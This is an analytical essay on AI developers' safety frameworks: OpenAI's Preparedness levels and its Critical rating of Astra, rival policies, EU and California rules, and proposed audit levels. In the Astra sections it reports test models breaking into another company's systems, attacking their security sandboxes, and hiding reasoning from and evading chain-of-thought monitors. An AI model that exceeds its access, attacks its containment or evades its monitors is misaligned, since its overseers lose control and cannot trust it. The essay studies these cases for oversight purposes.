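OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published its own graded levels, called the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, three months after Anthropic. Like Anthropic, OpenAI writes its own levels, tests its own models and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. In September 2026 it placed a model at the top level, which Anthropic never did under its old levels.

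### What the levels require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers three kinds of ability that could lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical level if it creates a new kind of danger.

| Ability | High | Critical |
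|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic training create known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making a threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
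| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in four weeks instead of the twenty it took in 2024 |

At the High level, OpenAI must secure the model against theft while developing it, but needs protections against misuse only before outsiders can use it. Protections against misuse may include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its users and limiting access to people OpenAI trusts. For cybersecurity, before its own staff use the model on a large scale, OpenAI must also guard against the model taking harmful actions that nobody asked for. For self-improvement, the High level requires only protection against theft.

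At Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The framework lists the security practices for High, such as approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, but has no such list for Critical. Instead, it requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined in much the same way. OpenAI's wording at least meant that leaving the standard unwritten would delay any model that reached Critical.

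Neither level sets a fixed standard that safeguards against misuse must meet. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation to the chief executive or a delegate, who decides. The same leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without the group, although the board can reverse the decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

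### From four levels to two

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI planned to score each model before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if its score with safeguards was Medium or lower, and continue developing it only if that score was High or lower. Safeguards therefore had to lower a Critical model's score by at least one level before development could continue, and by at least two before release.

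OpenAI dropped Low and Medium in 2025, saying they "were not operationally involved" in its work. That fairly describes Low, but Medium had been the highest level at which OpenAI would release a model. The new version replaced that limit with the Safety Advisory Group's judgment because OpenAI had come to see rerunning capability tests on a safeguarded model as a flawed way to measure safeguards. A model that refuses every test question may still answer once somebody finds a jailbreak.

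*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, another critique, concedes that every decent model was at least Medium by then, but argues that the lower levels had helped people think about how dangerous different models were. Without the lower levels, the public also loses a formal sign that a new kind of risk is growing before it reaches High.

The other changes strengthened the framework in some ways and weakened it in others. In 2023, a model counted as Critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit flaws "across all software projects", which perhaps no model ever will. The 2025 wording, "many hardened real-world critical systems", made the strictest requirements apply sooner. But OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, and moved a model's ability to survive and copy itself, once grounds for a Critical rating, to a list of research topics without levels. OpenAI also weakened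 outside checks. In 2023 it promised that independent parties would audit the evaluations, but in 2025 it promised outside testing only if it thinks a model warrants it, and "when available and feasible".

### If a competitor is less careful

The 2025 framework allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

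The argument for the clause is that if attackers can already use a competitor's unguarded model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model protect few people. This holds only if the competitor's model is about as useful to attackers, which the condition about overall risk is presumably meant to ensure. But the clause also ties OpenAI's minimum to the least careful developer. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards as far as the clause allows, they might end up only slightly better than the worst on the market.

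Having to announce the change should discourage this. But under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group must also consider the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges a release, and OpenAI does not have to announce how much that risk affected the decision. A careless competitor could therefore influence an ordinary release decision without the public knowing. OpenAI's announcements about Astra, its first Critical model, do not cite either provision.

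### The first High models

OpenAI has usually treated models as High before it had proof that they reached that level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company set out stronger safeguards for biology in June 2025, as its models approached the threshold. A month later, it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology without definite evidence that it could help a novice enough to meet that level. It took the same precaution in cybersecurity in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

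These decisions resemble Anthropic's early move to ASL-3. OpenAI knew what High required and could still sell the models, so the decisions are weak evidence of what it would do at a level that might stop development.

OpenAI also improved its safeguards within the High level. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the company strengthened its protections against cyber misuse with each launch after February. With GPT-5.6, for example, it added detectors that look for signs of misuse in the model's internal activity. No change of level required these improvements, so OpenAI had not treated the High rating as a reason to stop making them.

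The framework left a gap at the High level, though, because it required protection against a model's own harmful actions when staff used the model widely, but not during training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring had not covered every training run in which models could use tools. In August 2026, OpenAI began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) with tool use on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High. This raised its requirements for High models without changing the framework's text.

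### Astra reaches the top level

Two events forced OpenAI to act in the summer of 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model whose abilities the company had underestimated broke into another company's systems during testing. Separately, Astra, a model still in development, did unexpectedly well in cybersecurity tests.

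| Date (2026) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, kept its largest planned run on hold, and said it would change the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
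| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The rating itself seems cautious. The definition refers to "many" well-defended critical systems, while the expert tests OpenAI describes covered a browser and an operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. A company that wanted to avoid the top level could have asked for more examples first. OpenAI may have had other, unpublished evidence, but nothing here suggests that it understated the hazard rating, which was the main worry with car makers.

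OpenAI prepared for a possible Critical rating later than in the worked example in its 2023 framework. In that example, staff forecast a Critical cybersecurity rating six months ahead. Training stops until safeguards bring the remaining risk down to High, and an outside audit confirms this before development continues. With Astra, OpenAI concluded after a few days of tests that the model might be Critical, and released it four weeks later. It planned for government agencies and AI safety organizations to test the model, but the 2025 framework allowed development to continue without an outside audit.

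The 2023 version assigned the forecasting to a dedicated Preparedness team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that the company disbanded this team in July 2026, shortly before the Astra tests. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### What Critical required and what OpenAI did

OpenAI continued the development work on Astra that met its new security requirements and paused the rest until it could be moved to better-protected systems. The company can use the framework's wording to defend its decision not to halt all development. Until 1 September it had found only that Astra might be Critical, and by the time it confirmed the rating it had described the safeguards it thought necessary. If those descriptions count as a Critical standard, OpenAI had already met the condition for ending a halt when the halt would have begun.

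They probably do not count. *Path to Astra* sets the aims of stopping malicious users from carrying out serious attacks with the model and of detecting and containing harmful actions by the model itself. The August posts add security measures such as isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and encryption of the weights. This is a partial list of controls spread over several announcements. It sets no standard for how well a safeguard must work, so nobody outside the company can use it to judge the next Critical model.

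OpenAI had also stated in the framework that it expected, but did not promise, to update the document before any model reached Critical. The order matters because a company that writes a standard in advance cannot fit it to a model that is waiting for release. In this case, OpenAI confirmed the rating, described the safeguards and declared them sufficient in a single post two days before the launch.

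The safeguards themselves were substantial. In OpenAI's tests of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about a fifth as many got through. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

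OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company admitted the limits would block some legitimate work by defenders. Access to the model as a whole was less restricted. Selected organizations got it first, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were due to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

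One of OpenAI's main safeguards for Astra is monitoring the reasoning it writes while working. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses a weakness in this safeguard: Astra controls its reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Astra behaved better than Sol overall, so the weakness may matter little for now. But the framework does not specify how reliable monitoring must be at the Critical level, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the weakness should have delayed the release.

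### Did the level force costly action?

OpenAI's announcements support the view that it did. The company acted when it could not rule out the top rating, without waiting to confirm it. It paused some Astra work, delayed parts of the model's development and release, and accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research. It also began to monitor all use of Astra with tools, a requirement it links directly to its finding on 7 August.

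The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, adding roughly 20% to what the monitored work needs. Constantin describes this as "a fifth of the machine", which is slightly too high, since an extra 20 units for every 100 is a sixth of the total. The 20% applies only to the monitored work, not to all of OpenAI's computing.

But not everything that happened in August can be attributed to the level. *Path to Astra* explains the two-week training pause as a response to the security incident, and OpenAI might have paused without any framework. The largest run stayed on hold longer while the company set stricter training requirements, and both events contributed to those requirements. The clearest effects of the level are the extra monitoring and the pause in Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements.

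The less favourable reading is that OpenAI changed what Critical meant once a model reached it. In April 2025, OpenAI was supposed to stop development if a model reached that level before there was a written standard. By September 2026, it could continue development under tighter security and release the model as soon as it was satisfied with its own safeguards. OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra four days before it confirmed the rating. A reader of the 2025 framework would probably have expected a longer stop and a published standard before work resumed.

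Both readings are partly right. The Critical level led OpenAI to do more than it had done for its High models, and the company disclosed facts it could have kept quiet. But the strictest part of the rule depended on a standard that OpenAI had not written and could write whenever it needed to, so the halt could last only as long as OpenAI chose. If the company had published the Critical standard in 2025, with minimum results for each safeguard, Astra would have been a much better test of whether the level could hold a model back.

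Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity also leaves no higher level that could trigger stricter safeguards. A later model could be far better at attacking computers and would still be Critical, so OpenAI will have to change what Critical requires to tighten safeguards further.

### The unfinished rewrite

OpenAI apparently had not published a new framework by early December 2026. In May, it called the existing one "the foundation" of its approach when it published a separate document on its legal duties. In August, it said it would "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards in both training and deployment. The posts from 7 October to 9 November on its news page, *Safety*, do not include a new version. High and Critical therefore remain the official levels, and the framework still lacks the Critical standard.

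OpenAI has also added requirements outside the framework. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. The company hopes to develop these documents into safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. At the time of publication, it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

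OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, arranges safeguards by stage: research, use by staff, and release. If the new framework does the same, every advanced model might have to pass a review at each stage, whatever its level.

Such a system could be stricter than the present one, in which many requirements begin only at High. It could also remove a useful public signal. OpenAI announced on 7 August that Astra might have crossed a threshold the company had published sixteen months earlier, so outsiders could compare its actions with what it had written. They could not make that comparison with internal reviews unless OpenAI published the criteria and the results.

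## Other developers' safety policies and the laws built on them

Anthropic hoped its 2023 policy would start a race to the top. If it did, other companies should have copied its demanding parts as well as the idea of having a policy, and later versions of their own policies should be stricter than the first.

### What spread and what did not

The idea spread quickly. OpenAI published a policy three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind published its first version in May 2024, according to its *Frontier Safety*. That same month, sixteen companies promised at an intergovernmental summit in Seoul to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one. Anthropic deserves only part of the credit, because METR had proposed policies of this kind before Anthropic wrote one, and the Seoul promise also put pressure on companies.

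METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies.

| Element | Policies with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 | – |
| Oversight of the policy | 12 | – |
| Plans to update the policy | 12 | – |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| A timetable for tests | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
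| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

A company can promise oversight and updates without risking delaying a product. Commitments that could cause a delay are less common. A quarter of the policies have no capability thresholds, so they don't specify when the company must do more. Some of these gaps are reasonable, since Cohere and NVIDIA focus more on the risks of particular uses than on catastrophes.

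Weak and strong promises also count equally. NVIDIA counts as having a condition for halting development because it mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". xAI counts as having conditions for halting release because it had required its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time in a test that pressures models to lie.

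Companies also set similar thresholds at different capability levels. OpenAI's High level starts when a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Amazon's starts when a model would let a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon. A model could reach OpenAI's threshold well before Amazon's, so even if the two companies promised identical safeguards, they could apply them at very different times.

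### Security and stopping at five companies

The next table compares what five companies promise about protecting a model's weights and halting its development. The Microsoft and Amazon entries and Meta's security entry come from METR's comparison. The rest come from the companies' 2026 documents.

| Company | Security for the weights | Would development stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Level 2+ for misuse thresholds, 3 or 4 for automated AI research | Continues if Google judges security adequate |
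| Meta | At the critical threshold, protection as far as "technically feasible and commercially practicable" (version 1.1) | Continues once Meta has validated its safeguards |
| xAI | A written goal that names the attackers, including state-sponsored ones | Yes, unless xAI judges the risks acceptable |
| Microsoft | At High, protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders | Yes, if Microsoft cannot reduce the risk enough |
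| Amazon | Measures against unauthorized access, with no attacker named | No, Amazon promises only to withhold the model |

Google DeepMind has raised the security level it recommends for models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or mass manipulation. In September 2025 it recommended RAND's level 2. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state, such as background checks and a team that looks for intruders around the clock.

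The April version also added "tracked" capability levels, which require Google to assess and reduce some risks before a model reaches the main threshold. In the three-firm example, adding a lower level let firm B do less. Here the model's abilities determine the level, which should prevent that, but Google still has some choice. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of GovAI's team, points out that the two levels for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons differ only in whether the harm would be "significant" or "severe". The framework does not explain what that difference means in practice.

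Google can also avoid the recommended security levels. It may treat its security as adequate if other models with similar abilities are protected to the same level, and it may lower a recommendation if comparable public models have weaker protection. Google argues that its recommendations will work only if the whole field follows them, which makes sense for theft because a thief can take the least protected of several similar models. But if every company reasons this way, each can justify its security by citing the others', and none has to reach level 2+.

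Google has been more cautious than these exceptions might suggest. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that on 30 September Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now. OpenAI had limited access to Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities four weeks earlier. Google may have followed OpenAI's example, or both companies may have reacted to the same danger.

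Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Google recommends level 3 security only once AI has substantially accelerated AI progress, so this finding gives it no reason to move up to that level yet. A month later, Anthropic declared that it had met its own threshold for AI research. The companies may really differ in how much AI speeds up their research, but they also use different definitions, and each decides for itself whether it has met its threshold.

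Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the second version of the company's framework "more rigorous", and in some respects it is. The new version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds loss of control to the risks it covers and commits Meta to publishing a detailed report with each major release. Its thresholds depend on whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a dangerous scenario, which a model can do much sooner than "uniquely enable" one, as the first version required.

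Meta has softened its wording on stopping development. In version 1.1, Meta wrote that if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development". In the same sentence in version 2, Meta promises only to carry out the measures in a table. The new introduction makes further development depend on tested safeguards, so Meta is not completely free to continue. But outsiders could have held Meta to the old sentence more easily.

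xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, moved in both directions. In 2025 it claimed to protect its most important model information from "a motivated non-state actor" and had no condition for halting development. The June 2026 framework from xAI (2026) extends the list of attackers to insiders and state-sponsored groups, and allows development to continue only if the risks are acceptable. Its security measures draw on the newest revision of the NIST requirements behind CMMC's level 2.

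However, xAI's policy has become harder to check. The December 2025 version still described "quantitative thresholds" (xAI, 2025), but the June version's passages on weapons and loss of control mention benchmarks without giving pass marks. The old pass mark for honesty was very low, but an outsider could test whether a model met it.

Microsoft made the firmest promise to stop. Its security promise at the High level is close to RAND's level 3, above Google's 2+ for similar dangers. Such a promise requires little of a company until a model reaches the threshold. Amazon describes strong practices, including encrypted model data and hardware keys for staff, but does not specify which attackers they should stop. METR's comparison shows the two companies' commitments in December 2025, but not whether they were strengthening or weakening them.

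These changes look more like convergence than a race to the top. Companies have generally promised stronger security, and their policies cover more risks. Their promises to stop have not strengthened overall, because xAI added one while Meta softened its wording and Anthropic dropped its implied commitment. Google may also have influenced Anthropic. In September 2025, Google was already recommending level 4 security for fully automated AI research, on the condition that the whole field adopted it. Five months later, Anthropic moved the same level from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry. Companies can copy each other's reasons for doing less as well as for doing more, although the timing does not prove that Anthropic copied Google.

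### What the law fixes

xAI's new promise about development closely follows a European text. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety chapter must write a safety framework, decide which risks are acceptable, and proceed with a model only if its risks are.

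Signatories must also define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies must also outline the safeguards for each tier and estimate when their models will pass the highest tier reached so far. The Code therefore requires a company to always have a written tier above the highest one its models have reached. Anthropic never fully had one beyond ASL-3, and OpenAI no longer has one in cybersecurity.

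The company still decides how demanding that tier is. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, notes that its tiers and safeguards are "not prescribed by the Code of Practice". One sample tier covers a model that succeeds half the time at hacking problems that would take a typical expert eight hours. The template requires RAND's level 3 security before a company develops such a model. Google recommends only level 2+ at its own cybersecurity threshold, and the Code does not specify which level is right.

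The Code also sets lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already gone through a full assessment. Its developer need not repeat the full assessment every six months, give independent evaluators free access, or publish summaries of its framework and reports. This avoids duplicate work and rewards a company for not adding risk. But the model is compared with a level of risk that somebody has already accepted, so a company gains nothing more by reducing risk below that level.

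The Code also exempts a company from its security commitment for any model less capable than one anybody can download. The exemption is sensible, because stealing such a model would gain an attacker little. But each release of a stronger open model exempts more models from the commitment, much as OpenAI's competitor clause could lower that company's safeguards.

California's SB 53 lets the company decide even more. According to the website TensorFeed, the law took effect on 1 January 2026 and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law covers models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets its capability thresholds, which "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", so tiers are optional. New York's RAISE Act also requires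 large developers to publish a framework.

Under California's SB 53, a single incident counts as a catastrophe only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers far larger disasters. A company whose thresholds address only those would probably have to consider smaller ones to comply with SB 53.

### Does compulsory publication hold practice down?

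These laws could encourage companies to settle for modest safety frameworks, since even a modest framework complies if the company follows it. Under SB 53, a company that promises more also has more promises it could break, so the legally safest framework is one that describes what the company already does.

The two companies with the longest-standing policies now put their legal duties and their other commitments in separate documents. OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework for its legal obligations, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic also has a separate compliance document, according to the GovAI post, which describes the separation as unnecessary. The companies may do this for convenience, since California and the EU require different paperwork. But if regulators enforce only the compliance document, a company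 can loosen its stricter policy without breaking the law.

Supporters of these laws can reply that disclosure and enforcement push standards up. Meta's softer wording is visible only because both versions are public, and customers, journalists and recruits can now compare safety plans that companies once kept private. Signatories of the EU Code must give the AI Office their unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to demand information, inspect models and order recalls.

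The Code also requires frameworks to be "state-of-the-art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. If the AI Office took this literally, an improvement at one company would raise what it expected of the others. This rising standard would have legal force, unlike Anthropic's voluntary promise to match its competitors. But someone has to decide when one company's improvement becomes a requirement for all. The AI Office could show that it is willing to make that decision by rejecting a framework because its tiers are too lenient.

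xAI provides the best evidence for this reply so far. It had no condition for halting development in METR's 2025 count, and adopted one in language close to the Code's. Meta now plans to send authorities summaries of the risks from using its models internally, which SB 53 requires of large developers every three months or on another reasonable schedule. So the law has probably improved what the less committed companies promise and report. There is much less evidence that it has improved their safeguards, or that it has pushed the more committed companies any higher.

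### Attempts to agree on a shared level

If each company sets its own level, nobody decides how much risk the public should bear in total. Suppose five companies each accept a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and their risks are independent. Even if every company keeps to its limit, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9%, almost five times the risk that any one of them accepted.

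Standard tiers would make such sums possible. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) report on an Oxford meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, and propose basing tiers on the likelihood and severity of harm where researchers can estimate them, as the nuclear and aviation industries do. In their illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. For risks too uncertain to quantify, they recommend basing tiers on scenarios, with the full scenario as the top tier and early signs of it as lower tiers.

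This would improve on tests of ability alone, because a model's danger also depends on who can use it and how well others can defend themselves. Cybersecurity is a promising place to start, since organizations already report attacks, and small incidents will probably come before large ones. There is no comparable record for loss of control. Caputo and colleagues also say that who sets the levels is "an important political question" that governments were leaving to the companies. Their memo gives a method for building tiers but no cut-offs.

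OpenAI has since proposed that the companies choose limits together. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, suggested evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. These common limits would replace each company's own threshold, so no company could gain time by defining its threshold more generously.

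The suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to one in two lowers the perplexity to 2. Lower scores mean better predictions, so a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before its model could score below each limit. Unlike most measures of AI safety, perplexity is a single number that companies can calculate in the same way, provided they agree on the text and how to divide it into words.

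Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which its co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection seems especially strong. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its prediction of ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit while its model became more dangerous. Refrigerator makers were less able to qualify for the EPA's label without serving its purpose, because it measured the electricity use it was meant to reduce.

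Even with a better measure, the companies would have to agree on which safeguards are adequate at each limit. Anthropic's retreat from SL4 suggests that this will be harder than agreeing on the measure.

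## Audit and conformance levels proposed for AI

If companies agree on common limits, outsiders will have to check that they keep to them. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four levels for such checks, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Its lead author, former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, launched AVERI the same month, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the non-profit plans some pilot audits but does not aim to be the auditor itself. Several of his co-authors work for organizations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, or for a company that insures against AI risks. These organizations would get more work if AI companies followed the paper's advice.

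### What each level involves

The cost estimates below come from the paper, which stresses that they are very uncertain. The dates for the two highest levels assume heavy investment in new auditing techniques.

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | Feasible from | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with and without its safety filters, and a few internal documents | Now | $300,000–$600,000 |
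| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Some of the models' inner workings, samples of training logs, records of computing use, past incidents, and staff from several departments | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and safety decisions, with authority to examine anything | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this plus tamper-evident records, the computing hardware itself and unannounced inspections | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

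The levels differ most in how far the auditor has to take the company's word.

| Level | What an audit can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out, practices that differ from the documents, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Negligence, selective reporting of test results, and policies that staff ignore in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample, secret systems and sophisticated fraud |
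| AAL-3 | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, or collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4 | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Suppose a company tests its main model carefully but gives one large customer a version with a weaker safety filter. An AAL-1 auditor examines the main model, finds its filter working and correctly reports no problem with that model. An AAL-2 auditor also reads release records and interviews staff, and will find the second version if it falls within the sample. An AAL-3 auditor can inspect every version, and automatic monitoring should show when somebody changes a filter. AAL-4 is for cases where the company may also be falsifying the records. One use the paper gives for it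 is checking an agreement between the United States and China.

A higher AAL gives outsiders more reason to believe an auditor's conclusion, but it does not mean that the company is safer. In CMMC, by contrast, a higher level means that a contractor meets more security requirements. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A company with a clean AAL-1 report may be more dangerous than one with a critical AAL-3 report. Settling at AAL-1 would therefore mean relying on weak evidence when better evidence is available and the danger warrants it.

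### The recommended floor

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all "frontier" developers, whose systems are at most a year behind the best. It recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them, and suggests that this group might include any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the best at the time. It doesn't say when companies should go beyond AAL-2, and proposes that new institutions decide this as evidence accumulates.

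There is a good case for starting at AAL-1. In late 2025 most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and few had more than several weeks. The paper estimates that a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI, mostly in a handful of non-profits and government institutes. A minimum of AAL-2 would have required this group to spend several months on each company, using methods that nobody had yet standardized. AAL-1 was achievable and would still have been a large step for developers that had hardly any outside scrutiny.

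The paper describes AAL-1 as the peak of existing practice, so reaching it would require little change from the leading companies. The paper also acknowledges that work at this level would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. It includes AAL-1 because the level is better than self-assessment. That is reasonable, but it lets companies use the word "audit" for something an accountant might call a review.

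### Why AAL-1 could become the resting place

AAL-1 costs least, but price is probably a minor consideration. Even for the smallest company subject to California's heaviest duties, a $1 million audit would equal about 0.2% of annual revenue. Access is a bigger obstacle, because AAL-2 auditors need to see training records and internal safety documents, and at least two frontier companies have had research secrets stolen. Staff must also spend time answering auditors' questions, often just before a release.

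A deeper audit is also more likely to find something embarrassing. In an invented example, one company in five has a serious hidden fault, an AAL-1 audit finds 30% of such faults, and an AAL-2 audit finds 70%. If neither raises false alarms, a clean AAL-1 report lowers the estimated chance of a fault from 20% to about 15%, and a clean AAL-2 report lowers it to 7%. But a company that suspects it has a fault more than doubles its chance of exposure by choosing AAL-2 over AAL-1, and it gains nothing in return if customers only ask whether it has had an audit.

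A company that is confident in its safeguards has the opposite incentive, provided that customers understand the levels. It could use AAL-2 to set itself apart from competitors unwilling to go beyond AAL-1. The paper proposes that every audit report and its public summary state the level of assurance, which would help. This is easy and worth doing, but companies and journalists will probably still write just "audited" in press releases and headlines.

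### What could move companies higher

The paper relies partly on buyers, suggesting that governments could require an audit at a stated level before buying AI services, with stricter requirements for health and defence. This is the most direct of its proposals, because a company that needs the contract must reach the level. But if procurement officers copy AAL-1 from the paper as the standard requirement, they will keep companies at that level, much as contract clauses may help to keep CMMI suppliers at level 3. Buyers also have little influence over developers that hardly sell to anyone yet. The paper's example is Safe Superintelligence, which doesn't prioritize releasing products.

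Insurers could offer better terms to businesses that use audited models, which would give developers a commercial reason to undergo audits. For that to work, businesses have to know whether their existing policies cover harm from AI, so the paper recommends that governments decide insurers' pending requests to exclude such harm. According to the paper, insurance would help mainly with ordinary failures in use, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files. The risks of developing a frontier model are too uncertain for insurers to price, and AAL-1 is least adequate for those same risks.

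To keep auditors honest, the paper proposes an oversight body modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of US public companies. The proposed body could repeat an audit with the same access, compare the results and withdraw a careless auditor's accreditation. This would stop an auditor from selling AAL-1 work as AAL-2, but would not by itself make a company buy AAL-2. The body could also define the levels more precisely, since the paper calls its own definitions "preliminary sketches".

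Supervision would matter even at the higher levels, because AI companies now choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. In other fields, an auditor's independence is questioned when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor with six equally large clients would get about 17% from each, and there are few frontier developers. The paper requires funding from a source other than the audited company only at AAL-3.

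Finally, the paper proposes that each certificate state the model version, safety settings and type of use it covers, and lapse when any of these changes significantly. This could remove much of AAL-1's cost advantage. A company that bought a new AAL-1 audit for each of four major releases a year would spend between $1.2 million and $2.4 million, comparable to the cost of AAL-2. An AAL-2 audit would need updating too, but its findings about management and safety culture should stay valid longer, and the paper suggests reviewing those only once or twice a year.

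As under CMMC, having to pay for a new assessment after every significant change could discourage companies from improving their security. The paper warns auditors against overreacting to changes, but there is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as significant. A company can also renew at AAL-1 indefinitely, so this rule keeps the evidence current without requiring it to be stronger.

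### Audits up to December 2026

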